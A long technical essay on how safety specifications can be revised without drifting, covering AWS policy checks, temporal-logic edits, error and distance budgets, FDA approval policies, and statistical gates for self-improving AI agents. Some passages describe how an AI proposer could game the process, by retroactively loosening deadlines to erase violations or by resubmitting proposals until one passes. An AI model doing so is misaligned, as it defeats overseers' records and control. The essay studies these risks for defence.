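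AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes a tool that reports whether an edited policy grants any access that a reference policy, chosen by the customer, does not. A component called Zelkova translates both policies into logic and runs several solvers on the result. If the solvers cannot settle the question, which AWS says is rare, the check fails.

Each revision can be compared with the existing version or with some other policy that the customer keeps fixed. If every revision passes, both choices give the same guarantee, because tightening is transitive. If someone overrides a failed check, however, later comparisons with the existing version accept the override as part of the baseline, while comparisons with a fixed reference continue to flag it.

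The check compares only the text of the policies. A policy may grant access to members of an organisation, but the check doesn't include the membership list. If the organisation admits a thousand new people, more people have access, but the check detects no change.

*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) describes the checks for Cedar, a newer AWS policy language, and reports that AWS uses Zelkova a billion times a day. Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, so a pass is reliable but a failure may be a false alarm. The Cedar analyses are both sound and complete, provided the solver is correct. Torlak's team proved this in Lean, a proof assistant, and found subtle mistakes in Cedar's translation while doing so. An error in the comparison could cause a loosening to be certified as safe. The proofs took 505 person-hours, compared with 111 for the code they cover.

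### Testing a temporal formula edit by edit

Policies for single actions are the easy case. Safety specifications often concern sequences, such as an alarm and the shutdown that has to follow it, and engineers write these in temporal logic. Signal temporal logic adds numerical conditions and time windows. In this notation, the water plant's baseline is

always (concentration ≤ 4.0) and always (alarm ⇒ eventually within [0, 10 s] pump off)

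A reviewer can often classify a revision from the edits alone, without comparing the formulas as a whole. Gundana and Kress-Gazit (2023), in *Online Modifications for Event-based Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, list the edits that a user may make to a robot's task while the robot is carrying it out. The user can join a new requirement to the old formula with "and", offer an alternative with "or", replace a numerical condition, or change a time window. They don't sort these into tightenings and loosenings, but the logic determines the direction of most of them:

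| Edit | Effect |
|---|---|
| Add a requirement with "and" | Tightens |
| Add an alternative with "or" | Loosens |
| Widen the window of "eventually" or "until" | Loosens |
| Widen the window of "always" | Tightens |
| Make a condition stricter in the "then" part of an implication | Tightens |
| Make a condition stricter in the "if" part | Loosens |

(An edit can also leave the meaning unchanged, for instance if the new requirement already followed from the old ones.)

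Widening the time window weakens an "eventually" requirement, because the system has more moments at which to satisfy it, but strengthens an "always" requirement, because the condition must hold at more moments. The last row of the table covers the redefinition of "alarm". Requiring two sensors instead of one makes the alarm condition stricter, which weakens the shutdown requirement because the alarm is in its "if" part.

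Gundana and Kress-Gazit illustrate their method with a robot that must come within distance 1 of the point (3, 4) no more than 7 seconds after an alarm. A user changes this in several ways at once:

- The deadline becomes 15 seconds, which is a loosening.
- The target becomes a circle of radius 0.5 around (3, 5). This circle is smaller, but part of it lies outside the old one, so the change permits some positions that the old formula ruled out.
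- The robot must also stay more than 0.5 from the point (1, 1) for 50 seconds, which is a tightening.
- As an alternative to all this, the robot may respond to an alarm by coming within distance 1 of (0, 4) inside 15 seconds. This is a loosening.

The revision as a whole loosens the specification, because a robot that goes straight to (0, 4) now complies and previously did not. A rule that allowed only tightening would forbid this revision and defeat the purpose here, because Gundana and Kress-Gazit want users to be able to give a robot more time when, for example, people are in its way.

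If every edit tightens the specification, the whole revision does too. A revision can also tighten overall when one of its edits loosens, because another edit can make up for it. For example, a user might extend a deadline from 10 to 12 seconds and add a separate requirement to finish within 8. The result is stricter, but the edit-by-edit test would reject it. Like Zelkova, the test is sound but not complete. Its advantage is speed, since it takes about as long as reading the formula.

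### What an exact answer costs

A complete test has to decide whether one formula implies another, and how hard that is depends on the language the formulas are written in. Torlak ran a demonstration tool on eight sample Cedar applications to check whether policies implied or duplicated one another, or always gave the same answer. The median check took less than 40 milliseconds to solve, and no application took more than 7 seconds in total.

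That speed comes partly from how AWS designed Cedar. The language groups users and resources into hierarchies in which no group can contain itself. The translation imposes this condition only on the groups that the policies could refer to, because a statement about all possible groups can leave a solver running without reaching an answer. The researchers proved that this restriction doesn't change the results.

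Checking that a revision only tightens the specification takes more computation in temporal logic. Sistla and Clarke proved in 1985 that the problem is PSPACE-complete for standard linear temporal logic, which has no numerical time windows, so every known method can take time exponential in the length of the formulas. If time is continuous and formulas can state exact deadlines ("precisely 10 seconds later"), no program can decide every case. Alur, Feder and Henzinger showed in 1996 that the problem is solvable if every time window has nonzero width, though solving it can take an exponential amount of memory.

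A rule therefore needs a policy for questions the solver can't finish. Refusing the revision, as AWS does, keeps the guarantee about the baseline. But a team may then have to write its specification in a less expressive language than it would like, or accept that some real tightenings will be refused.

### Where a tighter specification is more dangerous

Shi and colleagues write, "Narrowing is safe, since it only removes permissions." This is nearly true for an agent that handles email, where failing to act is usually an inconvenience, but much less true for a machine that people depend on.

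Removing allowed runs from a specification preserves every true statement of the form "all allowed runs have this feature". For example, if no allowed run exceeds 4.0 mg/L, no remaining run does either. But a true statement of the form "some allowed run has this feature" can become false, because the revision may remove every run that has the feature. Several properties that people want from a safe system have this second form.

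Allowing only tightening prevents drift towards permissiveness, but it doesn't guarantee that the system can still do its job. The water plant's baseline has an upper limit for chlorine but no lower one. A series of revisions could lower the limit from 4.0 to 3.9, then 3.8, and eventually zero. Every step is a tightening, so the rule allows it, but the plant would end up delivering undisinfected water, which can hurt people.

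A specification that contradicts itself allows no behaviour. Because the empty set is a subset of every set, such a specification passes any tightening-only check, whatever specification it revises. The solver can catch this case with a second query that checks whether the new formula has any solution. AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes a tool that does this for Cedar policies, reporting conditions that can never be true and sets of policies that deny every request of some kind.

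The extra check protects only what the specification requires. The plant's baseline sets no minimum, so a revision could lower the maximum to zero and still pass. If the baseline had included a minimum of 0.2 mg/L, lowering the maximum to 0.1 would have failed the check, because no concentration could meet both limits.

Having a solution is also a weak condition for a system that has to respond to events. Suppose a revision requires the pump to stop within zero seconds of an alarm. No pump can do this, yet the formula is satisfied by every run in which no alarm occurs. A better test is whether some controller can meet the specification whatever its surroundings do. An organisation can get much of this protection by adopting a new version only after at least one working controller has passed verification against it.

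A tightening can also forbid something the system needs for safety. Suppose the operators respond to complaints about interrupted treatment by adding a requirement that the pump must not stop between 6 and 9 in the morning. Adding a requirement always tightens a specification. But if an alarm sounds at 7, every option now breaks the specification, and a guard that blocks forbidden commands would block the emergency stop.

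A revision can tighten a policy by accident. In AWS's article on Cedar, a developer of a photo-sharing application splits one policy into three for readability. The original let people see their own photos and any public image file. The new version adds a rule that blocks access to private photos, and since a "forbid" rule overrides every "allow" rule, owners can no longer see their own private photos. A check that looks only for new access would pass this revision. The Cedar tool detected the change because it classifies a revision as equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable, where each version allows something that the other forbids. It reported this one as less permissive, although the developer had intended an equivalent policy.

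The remedy for a missing emergency stop is to run the comparison in both directions. The organisation writes down a set *L* of actions that must always remain available, such as stopping the pump, and accepts a revision only if

*L* ⊆ *S′* ⊆ *S*

where the sets now contain single actions rather than whole runs. The same solver can check both halves. The set *L* then needs protection of its own, because anyone who can shorten the list can remove the emergency stop in two steps.

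Tightening can also break confidentiality, though this is less obvious. Suppose a utility draws water from well A or well B and doesn't want outsiders to know which. Its public status page shows green or amber. The specification allows all four combinations of well and colour, so the colour doesn't reveal the well. A revision then allows only green with A and amber with B. This is a tightening, because both combinations were already allowed, but the status page now reveals which well is in use.

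Clarkson and Schneider gave a general account of such cases in *Hyperproperties* (2010). Whether an outsider can learn a secret depends on which runs are possible together, so checking runs one at a time can't settle it. They also identified a class of requirements that tightening cannot break, those where a few partial runs are enough to show a violation. For example, a requirement might say that two runs with the same public inputs must show the same public outputs. Tightening only removes runs, so it can't create a pair that breaks this rule. A utility could either write its secrecy requirement in that form or recheck the requirement for every version.

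### Assumptions run the other way

Another mistake is to misjudge which revisions tighten a specification. Many specifications are contracts, which guarantee a result if certain assumptions hold. For example, if the sensors work, the concentration never exceeds 4.0 mg/L. Adding an assumption, such as a steady inflow of water, weakens the guarantee, although the longer document may look stricter. A run with working sensors, an unsteady inflow and a concentration of 4.6 mg/L violates the old contract but satisfies the new one. If the assumptions contradict each other, every system satisfies the contract. Added assumptions weakened the main theorem in this way in the water tank project that Woodcock and colleagues examined.

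A tool or reviewer that compares clauses separately may mistake every addition for a tightening, but a solver that compares the complete formulas avoids this error. Giving each clause its own direction also prevents it, and Liskov and Wing's definition of a subtype already does so. A subtype's version of a method may require no more of the calling program than the original did, and it must guarantee at least as much. Likewise, in a revised contract, assumptions may only become weaker and promises may only become stronger. Any revision that follows both rules tightens the contract as a whole.

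### The five proposals under this rule

For the water plant, the rule refuses three proposals and permits two.

| Proposal | What the solver looks for | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limit from 4.0 to 4.1 | A concentration of at most 4.1 and above 4.0 | Found, refused |
| 2. Shutdown in 8 s, not 10 s | A shutdown time of at most 8 and above 10 | None, permitted |
| 3. Limit from 4.0 to 4.1 | As for proposal 1 | Found, refused |
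| 4. "Alarm" means two sensors | A run that satisfies the formula and violates the same formula | None, permitted |
| 5. Limit from 4.0 to 4.1 | As for proposal 1 | Found, refused |

Since the first rise fails, the third and fifth proposals also start from 4.0, and the limit never moves. Splitting the rise into smaller steps would not help, because the solver would find a concentration between the old and new limits however close they were. The check refuses every rise, even when there are good reasons for it, so a plant whose original limit was too low must keep it. Some designs therefore forbid loosening at certain times and allow it at others.

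The shorter shutdown time takes effect without anyone's approval. If the controller in use is too slow for it, the operators have to find a faster one or stop dosing.

The redefinition of "alarm" loosens the specification, but it passes because the specification's text stays the same and the solver treats "alarm" as the same condition in both versions. Gundana and Kress-Gazit's list of edits has the same gap, since users can change the robot's numerical conditions and deadlines, but the formula treats an event such as an alarm as a signal from outside. To catch the change, the solver would need each version's definition of "alarm" in its formula. It could then find a run that only the new version allows.

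## Limiting the total change across all revisions

A rule that forbids all loosening of a specification also forbids sensible loosening. An alternative is to permit loosening but set a limit in advance on the total across all revisions.

Most baselines probably leave some room for error, because people set the limits before anyone had run the system. Using some of that room can be reasonable once operators have experience, but a series of small revisions can use all of it without anyone having decided to. With a budget for total change, people decide once, at the outset, how far from the baseline is still acceptable, instead of making many small judgements.

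Limiting total change takes two budgets, one for the distance between the current specification and the baseline, and one for the probability of ever accepting a harmful revision by mistake. Neither is enough alone, because a specification can move far from the baseline through revisions that were all well supported by evidence, and a single mistaken revision can do damage without moving it far.

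### A budget for distance

A distance budget needs a metric, a function *d* that gives the distance between any two versions. It must be zero from a version to itself, the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality, which says that a detour is never shorter than the direct route:

*d*(A, C) ≤ *d*(A, B) + *d*(B, C)

Applying this repeatedly to a series of revisions gives

*d*(*S*₀, *S*ₙ) ≤ *d*(*S*₀, *S*₁) + *d*(*S*₁, *S*₂) + … + *d*(*S*ₙ₋₁, *S*ₙ)

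If the sizes of the revisions never add up to more than *B*, the specification can never be further than *B* from the baseline. Splitting a large change into small revisions can get around a cap on the size of each revision, but not a cap on the total, because the sizes of the pieces add up to at least the size of the whole.

An organisation can either keep a running total of the changes or measure *d*(*S*₀, *S*ₙ) directly. The running total is stricter. If the chlorine limit rises from 4.0 to 4.1 mg/L and falls back again ten times, the running total is 2 mg/L, although the specification is back where it started. Direct measurement gives a change of zero, but it requires keeping the baseline and being able to compare it with a version written years later.

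Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, keep a running total of performance changes in AI agents that rewrite their own prompts, code and tools. For each accepted update, they take the absolute change in the agent's expected score on each task and average it over the tasks that users bring. The total over all updates bounds how far the final agent's scores can be from the first agent's.

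Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, give a different reason for capping the total. An agent that keeps enlarging the range of patterns it can fit may improve its results each time, yet end up with a range too large for its data to support reliable learning. They prove that, under standard assumptions, the agent is still guaranteed to be able to learn if and only if every range it could ever reach stays under one fixed cap. Bounding each stage separately isn't enough, because the stages together may still have no bound.

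### What a distance can miss

The guarantee is only as good as the metric used to measure change, and there is no obvious metric for specifications. Adding up changes in the numbers, as Artikis's scheme can, treats safer and more dangerous changes alike. It also requires somebody to decide how many seconds of change in shutdown time count as much as a 0.1 mg/L change in chlorine. Some important edits change no number, such as the one that made a full tank count as safe in the project Woodcock and colleagues examined.

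A metric on behaviours avoids some of these problems. Let *d*(A, B) be the probability that one version allows a randomly chosen run and the other forbids it. The triangle inequality holds because if A and C differ on a run, B must differ from one of them on that run. To exclude tightenings from the total, the organisation can count only runs that the new version allows and the old one forbade. This quantity is not symmetric, but it still obeys the triangle inequality, which is the only property the budget requires.

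However, probability is a poor measure of danger. If only one run in 10,000 has one sensor trip without a second, requiring two sensors uses at most 0.0001 of the budget, even if those are the runs in which the alarm matters most. The average that Cai and colleagues use has the same weakness. A task that makes up one request in a thousand could go from certain success to certain failure and change the average by only 0.001. The probabilities also depend on how the controller behaves, and operators may retune it after each revision.

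A single total also says nothing about how changes combine, such as a higher chlorine limit with a less sensitive alarm.

### Why repeating a 5% test fails

Distance measures how much the specification has changed, but not whether the change was a good idea. To judge that, operators need evidence, such as a trial showing that a higher limit does no harm, and this evidence may be misleading.

Suppose a harmful revision has a 5% chance of passing the trial. If the operators test *n* harmful revisions independently, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 40% after 10 tests, 92% after 50 and 99.4% after 100. A proposer can therefore get a harmful revision through just by trying enough times. VEPA repeats its evidence check after every round, so it has this weakness.

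The remedy is to choose a total error budget δ and divide it among all the tests there will ever be. The first test gets δ/2, the next δ/4, the next δ/8, and so on. The guarantee takes three steps to prove:

1. Let δₖ be the share of test *k*. Each test must accept a harmful revision with probability at most δₖ, whatever happened in earlier tests.
2. The probability that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their probabilities. The chance of any wrong acceptance in *n* tests is therefore at most δ₁ + δ₂ + … + δₙ.
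3. With halving shares, this sum is δ(1 − 1/2ⁿ), which is less than δ however large *n* becomes.

The tests need not be independent, and the proposer may learn from earlier results, provided that each test uses fresh data.

Any series with a finite sum will do, but the choice strongly affects how much evidence later tests need. If δ = 5% and the shares halve each time, the tenth test gets about 0.005%. Under the schedule δ/[*k*(*k* + 1)], whose terms also add up to δ, it gets 0.045%. Hoeffding's inequality, one common way of computing the evidence needed, makes the number of observations proportional to ln(1/δₖ). The hundredth test then needs about 24 times as many observations as a single 5% test if the shares halve, and about 4 times as many under the other schedule.

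Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, points out that the natural-looking schedule δ/[2*k* ln²(*k* + 1)] adds up to about 1.69δ, so a nominal 5% budget would be 8.5%. Replacing the 2 with about 3.39 brings the total to δ.

Looking repeatedly at the results of one trial causes the same trouble as running many trials. If operators check every day and stop as soon as the figures look good, they give chance many opportunities to mislead them. A test that stays valid under repeated looks can be pictured as a bet:

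1. The tester starts with a wealth of 1.
2. Each observation compares the new version with the old one and gives a number *X* between −1 and 1, positive if the new version did better.
3. The tester multiplies the wealth by 1 + λ*X*, where λ, the fraction staked, is fixed before the observation arrives.
4. If the wealth ever reaches 1/δₖ, the revision passes.

When the new version is no better on average, the bet is fair or unfavourable, and by Ville's inequality the wealth has at most a δₖ chance of ever reaching 1/δₖ. For a 5% test, the target is 20. The tester can therefore check the wealth after every observation and stop at any time.

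### Bio-creep in medical software

The most thorough test of these ideas concerns changes to approved medical software. The FDA had traditionally approved only "locked" algorithms, which do not change after approval. In 2019 it proposed letting manufacturers update machine learning products under a protocol agreed in advance, but left the design of the protocol open. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) compared possible designs, assuming that a manufacturer might propose any change, including one that made the product worse.

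The concern was bio-creep, a problem known from drug trials. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new drug is at most slightly worse than an existing one. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, quality can decline step by step.

Feng and colleagues judge a diagnostic model by its sensitivity, the share of ill patients it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. A new model is acceptable relative to an old one if neither measure is lower by more than a margin ε and at least one is higher. Acceptability isn't transitive. Suppose one update lowers sensitivity by ε/2 and raises specificity by ε/4, and the next raises sensitivity by ε/4 and lowers specificity by ε/2. Each update is acceptable, but together they lower both measures by ε/4, so the final model isn't acceptable relative to the first.

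The study includes four simple policies. Fixed keeps the first model, and Blind approves every proposal. Reset tests each proposal at the 5% level against the model in use, and Baseline tests it at the same level against the first model approved. Fixed makes no errors because it approves nothing, but the other three don't address how errors accumulate over many tests.

The other two policies each control a new error rate:

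- The bad approval count (BAC) is the expected number of bad approvals within a sliding window of time. An approval is bad if the new model is unacceptable relative to any model approved earlier, not just the latest one.
- The bad approval and benchmark ratios (BABR) tolerate more mistakes if the product is really improving. A benchmark is an approved model that has proved strictly better than the previous benchmark. One ratio divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks, and the other does the same for models wrongly named as benchmarks. Dividing by all approvals would be easy to exploit, because a manufacturer could switch back and forth between two models that are acceptable to each other.

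Gate-keeping lets the policy compare a proposal with every earlier model without dividing the error budget among the comparisons. The policy runs the comparisons in a set order, from the oldest model to the newest, and stops at the first failure. A bad model must be unacceptable relative to at least one earlier model, so it can be approved only if it passes the first such comparison by mistake. If every comparison runs at level α, the chance of this is at most α, however many comparisons there are.

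Alpha-investing then sets the level for each proposal. The policy keeps a balance of permitted error and deducts some whenever it starts testing a proposal. BAC restores that amount when the test drops out of the window. BABR can also add to the balance by discovering a benchmark.

The researchers simulated each scenario 50 times with ε = 0.05, a window of 15 time steps and an error limit of 0.2 for BAC and BABR. In one scenario, proposals got gradually worse through the alternating trick described above. In another, they improved for 15 steps, then alternated between getting worse for ten steps and better for ten. In a third, every proposal was about 4 percentage points better than the model in use on both measures. The table shows sensitivity; the results for specificity were almost the same.

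| Policy | Worsening proposals, final model | Rising and falling proposals, final model | Rapid improvement, average over the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.788 | 0.697 | 0.682 |
| Blind | not reported | 0.711 | 0.790 |
| Reset | 0.715 | 0.801 | 0.771 |
| Baseline | 0.779 | 0.749 | 0.779 |
| BAC | 0.778 | 0.799 | 0.753 |
| BABR | 0.777 | 0.799 | 0.757 |

When proposals kept getting worse, Reset approved 9.9 models on average, counting the first, and lost about 7 points of sensitivity. BAC and BABR approved about two and lost one point. Baseline did just as well in that case, but it failed when the quality of proposals rose and fell, approving 43 models. It compares each proposal only with the original, so once the product had improved, almost any decline was still acceptable.

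BAC's control over revisions slowed improvement. When every proposal was a clear gain, all the policies except Fixed ended at about 0.80, but BAC averaged 0.753 along the way, compared with 0.790 for approving everything.

BAC combines both kinds of budget. The margin requires each approved model to be within ε of the best result any earlier approved model achieved, and the error limit makes bad approvals rare. But the error limit applies only within the window. Over the 200 steps of the first scenario, it would allow up to about 2.6 bad approvals, though almost none occurred.

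These results come from simulations in which patients mostly stayed the same. In a further test, every proposal was worse on average than the model in use, but performance fluctuated so that the proposal sometimes looked better. BAC averaged 0.687 over the run, compared with 0.712 for keeping the first model. Feng and colleagues advise checking that the ranking of models is reasonably stable before using their policies. This would be hard to check in a specification for an AI system that can influence its own measurements.

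### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A Gödel machine, proposed by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2003, is a theoretical program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement. Such proofs are infeasible for systems that learn from noisy data. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test and an error budget. When an untrusted proposer suggests a change, the method compares the old and new versions on the same cases and accepts the change only if the evidence of improvement is strong enough for that attempt's share of the budget.

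A 2026 revision of the paper proves that the probability of ever accepting a change that is not an improvement is at most δ, provided that every test is valid given the history and the shares add up to no more than δ. The gate requires strict improvement over the version in use, whereas Feng and colleagues' acceptability rule tolerates a small loss on one measure. Strict improvement is transitive as long as the objective stays the same, so comparing each new version with the previous one is enough to ensure, with probability at least 1 − δ, that the system never gets worse.

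In the algorithm as first published, the tester's wealth carried over from one proposal to the next, so strong evidence for a good change could help a bad one pass. In the revised experiments, the wealth resets to 1 for each test. The first version also reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on an image classification task. According to the revision, that figure used a mismatched baseline, and the gain over the matched baseline was 1.5 points. Two other reported successes no longer count as certified.

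Three newer experiments test the gate itself. In the first, a program repeatedly adjusted the settings of a numerical calculation:

- Adopting whatever looked good in a brief screening led to at least one bad change in 76.5% of 2,000 runs.
- The gate made no such mistakes, and its final success rate was 77.7%, compared with 75.8% for screening alone. It needed about nine times as many comparisons.
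- Testing each change at 5%, with no overall budget, also made no mistakes and cost slightly less.

The second experiment simulated 40 rounds of proposals. The gate accepted a change that was not an improvement in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs, compared with 3.4% to 4.0% for plain 5% tests. But nearly all the plain tests' extra mistakes were changes with no effect, and they accepted a harmful change in at most one run in 2,000. The gate also missed more good changes. When improvements were small, it accepted 0.3 of them per run, while the plain tests accepted 1.3.

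In the third experiment, the gate supervised the training of an image classifier. It accepted a change that raised accuracy by 11.9 points in a confirmation test with 25,000 paired comparisons. It rejected the next change, which gained 0.4 points in development but nothing in confirmation. A plain 5% test would have made the same two decisions. One run with two attempts can't show how often the gate makes mistakes in the long term.

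There is therefore a proof for lifetime control, but its practical advantage over ordinary testing has been small in the cases tried so far. The theorem concerns average performance on a declared objective, so it doesn't limit rare catastrophes. Wu and colleagues say that it also can't fix contaminated test data or a badly chosen objective. The objective is usually the part of a safety specification that people dispute.

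### A gate on 52 programming tasks

Sengupta builds on this gate for AI agents whose language model stays fixed while the surrounding prompts, tools and step limits change. The gate compares the old and new agents on the same tasks and calculates a lower bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction for how much the edit shifts the agent's results, because an edited agent changes the situations by which it is judged. The edit passes if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance. This tolerance makes drift possible again, because each accepted edit may make the agent slightly worse even when the evidence is perfect, and the error budget doesn't limit the number of such edits.

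The experiments used 52 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. With the full set of algorithms, an agent using GPT-5.5 solved 34 tasks, compared with 29 for a control that had the same scaffolding but no algorithms. With GLM 5.2, the agent solved 28, compared with 24 for the control. Sengupta switched the gate off in the main runs, so these gains don't measure its effect. One round of the gate took about 90 minutes, compared with 7 minutes for everything else combined.

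The gate ran on its own once. It accepted no edits, so the agent was in effect running the control configuration, yet the agent solved 36 tasks, more than the full system. Sengupta attributes the score to luck. If so, luck alone can account for a difference of 7 tasks, more than the gain of 5 reported for the whole system.

Sengupta does not prove that the combined system is safe. The statistical tools have proofs for settings where the proposer doesn't influence the evidence, and he leaves open whether the guarantee holds when the proposer does. He also notes that the gate may refuse every edit indefinitely.

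### When a budget runs out

A distance budget has a clear stopping point, reached when the next proposed loosening would exceed it. Proposals draw on the budget in the order they arrive, so two trivial loosenings can leave too little of it for an important one later.

An error budget fades instead. Wu and colleagues calculated the chance of accepting a real but modest improvement, one that wins 55% of its comparisons with the old version, from at most 512 comparisons:

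| Test | Permitted error | Chance of acceptance by their test | Highest chance for any test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain 5% test | 5% | 28.7% | 73.3% |
| Budget, 1st attempt | 2.5% | 23.6% | 62.0% |
| Budget, 10th attempt | 0.045% | 4.6% | 14.6% |
| Budget, 40th attempt | 0.003% | 1.0% | 4.0% |

Wu and colleagues prove that if there is a fixed bound on how strongly any one attempt's evidence can favour a change, the system will almost surely accept only finitely many changes, even if good proposals keep arriving. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Collecting more evidence for later attempts can delay or avoid it. Cai and colleagues found a related limit in their validation rule, which counts the whole permitted change on tasks the agent already handles as a possible loss. If the agent fails 10% of the time, the permitted change is 0.05 and measurement errors add 0.03, the rule cannot approve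 any change once the average score reaches 0.925.

A proposer can also exhaust the budget by submitting many weak proposals. Screening them first helps, because only proposals that reach the formal test need a share of the budget. Refunding the share after a rejection would let the proposer try again indefinitely at the same level, which brings back the problem of repeating a 5% test.

Starting a new budget when the old one runs out does not preserve the original guarantee. If each budget allows a 5% chance of a harmful acceptance, twenty independent budgets could allow up to a 64% chance of at least one. Distance budgets compound in the same way. If the chlorine limit can rise at most 5% above the baseline, and the current version becomes the new baseline each time that allowance is used up, the limit can double after 15 resets.

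Feng and colleagues conclude that no automatic policy they studied can both control errors indefinitely and approve good changes quickly. They suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and let the automatic policy handle changes in between. Each review acts as a reset that someone must justify with new evidence, so the guarantee covers only the time since the last review. Long-term protection then depends on whether the reviewers compare the product with the original or only with the version they last approved.

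### The five proposals under a 5% cap

Suppose the water plant's operators decide at the start that the chlorine limit may never rise above 4.2 mg/L, which is 5% over the baseline.

| Proposal | Limit above the baseline if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Raise the limit to 4.1 | 2.5% | Permitted |
| 2. Shutdown in 8 s, not 10 s | 2.5% | Permitted |
| 3. Raise the limit to 4.2 | 5.0% | Permitted |
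| 4. "Alarm" means two sensors | 5.0% | Permitted |
| 5. Raise the limit to 4.3 | 7.5% | Refused |

Only the last proposal fails, although it is the same size as the first. The final limit is 4.2 mg/L, and splitting the last 0.1 mg/L into smaller proposals would not move it further.

An error budget would not rule out any of the rises outright. If the budget totals 5% and each test gets half of what remains, the three rises would be tested at 2.5%, 1.25% and 0.625%. Under Hoeffding's inequality, the last test would need about 38% more observations than the first. The same calculation works when the revisions change temporal formulas rather than single numbers.

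The cap applies only to changes in the chlorine limit, so the redefinition of "alarm" does not count toward it. It would count if the distance also included sensors, as in the example based on Artikis's scheme.

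## Protecting a fixed core and revising the rest

The 4.2 mg/L cap in the last example is an envelope for one number. The operators chose the cap at the start, and they may raise or lower the limit under it as often as they like. Designers can apply the same idea to a whole specification by dividing it into a protected core, which no revision may change, and a remainder, which revisions may tighten or loosen inside a fixed envelope.

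The argument for this division is that the parts of a specification serve different purposes. In Lanotte's hospital example, the duty to respond to a critical low-oxygen alert is a safety requirement and should stay in force whatever changes on the ward. The usual delay depends on staffing, patients and sensors, so a time limit based on it may have to change when they do. A tightening-only rule treats the duty and the limit alike, so it would not let the ward lengthen the limit when conditions required it.

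The division also makes proposals easy to check, because a program needs only the proposed version, the core and the envelope. It doesn't need the revision history or a measure of distance between versions, and returning to an earlier setting doesn't use up any allowance for change. The people responsible also decide what may change before anyone has a particular revision to argue for, which matters if the proposer is a persuasive AI system.

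### Triggers and responses

Lanotte works with requirements of the form

A ⇒ B with probability at least λ, between *a* and *b* time units later

where A is a trigger and B is a response. For the ward, such a requirement might be that staff record an intervention 1 to 3 time units after a low-oxygen alert, at least 90% of the time. Each alert creates an obligation, which succeeds or fails by the time its window closes.

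The trigger and the response each have a protected part and an adaptive part, and the parts combine in different ways:

trigger = protected trigger **or** adaptive trigger

response = protected response **and** adaptive response

The triggers are joined by "or", so a revision can add or drop other triggers, but the protected trigger always creates an obligation. The required responses are joined by "and", so a revision can require more, but every response must still include the protected one. On the ward, the protected trigger would be an alert that the clinical protocol classes as critical, and the protected response would be a documented intervention.

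The numbers λ, *a* and *b* must come from the envelope, a fixed set of permitted combinations. The envelope can restrict the numbers jointly instead of giving each one a separate range. For example, a designer could allow a long window only with a high success rate, which would rule out pairs of settings that are acceptable separately but dangerous together.

A revision is admissible if it meets four conditions:

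- It leaves both protected parts unchanged.
- It replaces at most one of the two adaptive parts.
- It takes its numbers from the envelope.
- It changes something.

None of these conditions restricts the direction of a revision. One revision may lengthen the window, lower the required success rate or drop an adaptive trigger, and the next may undo all of these changes.

### Why the core survives any number of revisions

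Lanotte proves that after any chain of admissible revisions, every version has the original protected parts and numbers from the envelope. Every protected trigger still creates an obligation, and every successful response still includes the protected one. The proof is short:

1. The claims hold for the baseline by construction.
2. Suppose they hold for version *k*. The next revision copies the protected parts unchanged and takes its numbers from the envelope.
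3. "P or Q" is true whenever P is true, so the protected trigger still creates an obligation. "P and Q" is true only when P is true, so a successful response still includes the protected response. The claims therefore hold for version *k* + 1.

Successive revisions cannot take the specification outside the core and envelope, because the rule compares every version with the same fixed standard. This guarantee does not depend on the relation between successive versions, which isn't transitive. A single revision may not replace both the adaptive trigger and the adaptive response, but one revision may replace the trigger and the next may replace the response, so that restriction only slows change.

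The guarantee is only as strong as the loosest setting in the envelope, since a single admissible revision can move directly to it. Anyone who approves an envelope should therefore ask whether its loosest combination of settings would be acceptable permanently. The adaptive parts have no such bound, so revisions can eventually replace them with anything the core permits.

Designers choose the core, and the framework provides no way to check whether they chose well. Lanotte advises them to protect the situations that matter for safety rather than the typical ones. On the ward, that means critical alerts, not all alerts. He also advises protecting only the parts of the response whose absence is unsafe, because a core that protects too much can block revisions the system needs.

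### Which version judges an obligation

A revision can take effect while an obligation is still open. Suppose an alarm sounds at the water plant 5 seconds before the shutdown deadline changes from 10 seconds to 8, and the pump stops 9 seconds after the alarm. The shutdown met the 10-second deadline that applied when the alarm sounded, but missed the 8-second deadline that applied when the pump stopped.

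Under Lanotte's rule, each obligation remains subject to the version under which it arose. This shutdown would be held to the 10-second deadline and count as a success. The monitor for the old version keeps running until its last obligation is settled, and the new version applies only to later triggers.

If the current version instead judged every open obligation, loosening the deadline during an alarm could excuse a shutdown that was about to be late. A system with influence over its own specification could exploit this to clear violations before anyone recorded them. Lanotte also gives a counterexample in which two identical series of events produce different verdicts only because a revision took effect during one of them. Success rates would then depend partly on when people made revisions, which would make them less reliable as evidence for the next revision.

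### From proposal to new version

The protected parts determine what the specification asks for, but they don't ensure that anyone does it. A rule can require an intervention after every critical alert while the staff miss most of them. Lanotte therefore adds a statistical test to the structural conditions. A program called the governor runs the whole process:

1. A detector compares the success rate in the two most recent batches of obligations. If it has fallen by more than a set margin, the governor accepts proposals.
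2. The proposer suggests revisions. The governor discards the inadmissible ones and selects at most one of the rest.
3. The governor monitors the selected candidate alongside the version in force. It counts only obligations that arise after the selection and records whether each would have satisfied the candidate.
4. If the evidence is strong enough, the candidate takes effect from the next event. Until then, the old version stays in force.

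Because the third step uses only new cases, the data that inspired a candidate can't count in its favour, as they can in VEPA.

In Lanotte's first experiment, a program picked the best of eight candidates on early data and then tested it on fresh cases against a 90% success threshold. When the true success rate was 89.9%, adopting the candidate without a test was wrong in all 1,000 runs. An ordinary test, repeated as the cases came in, accepted it in 190 runs, while Lanotte's test, which accounts for repeated looks at the data, accepted it in none.

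### How an average hides a protected failure

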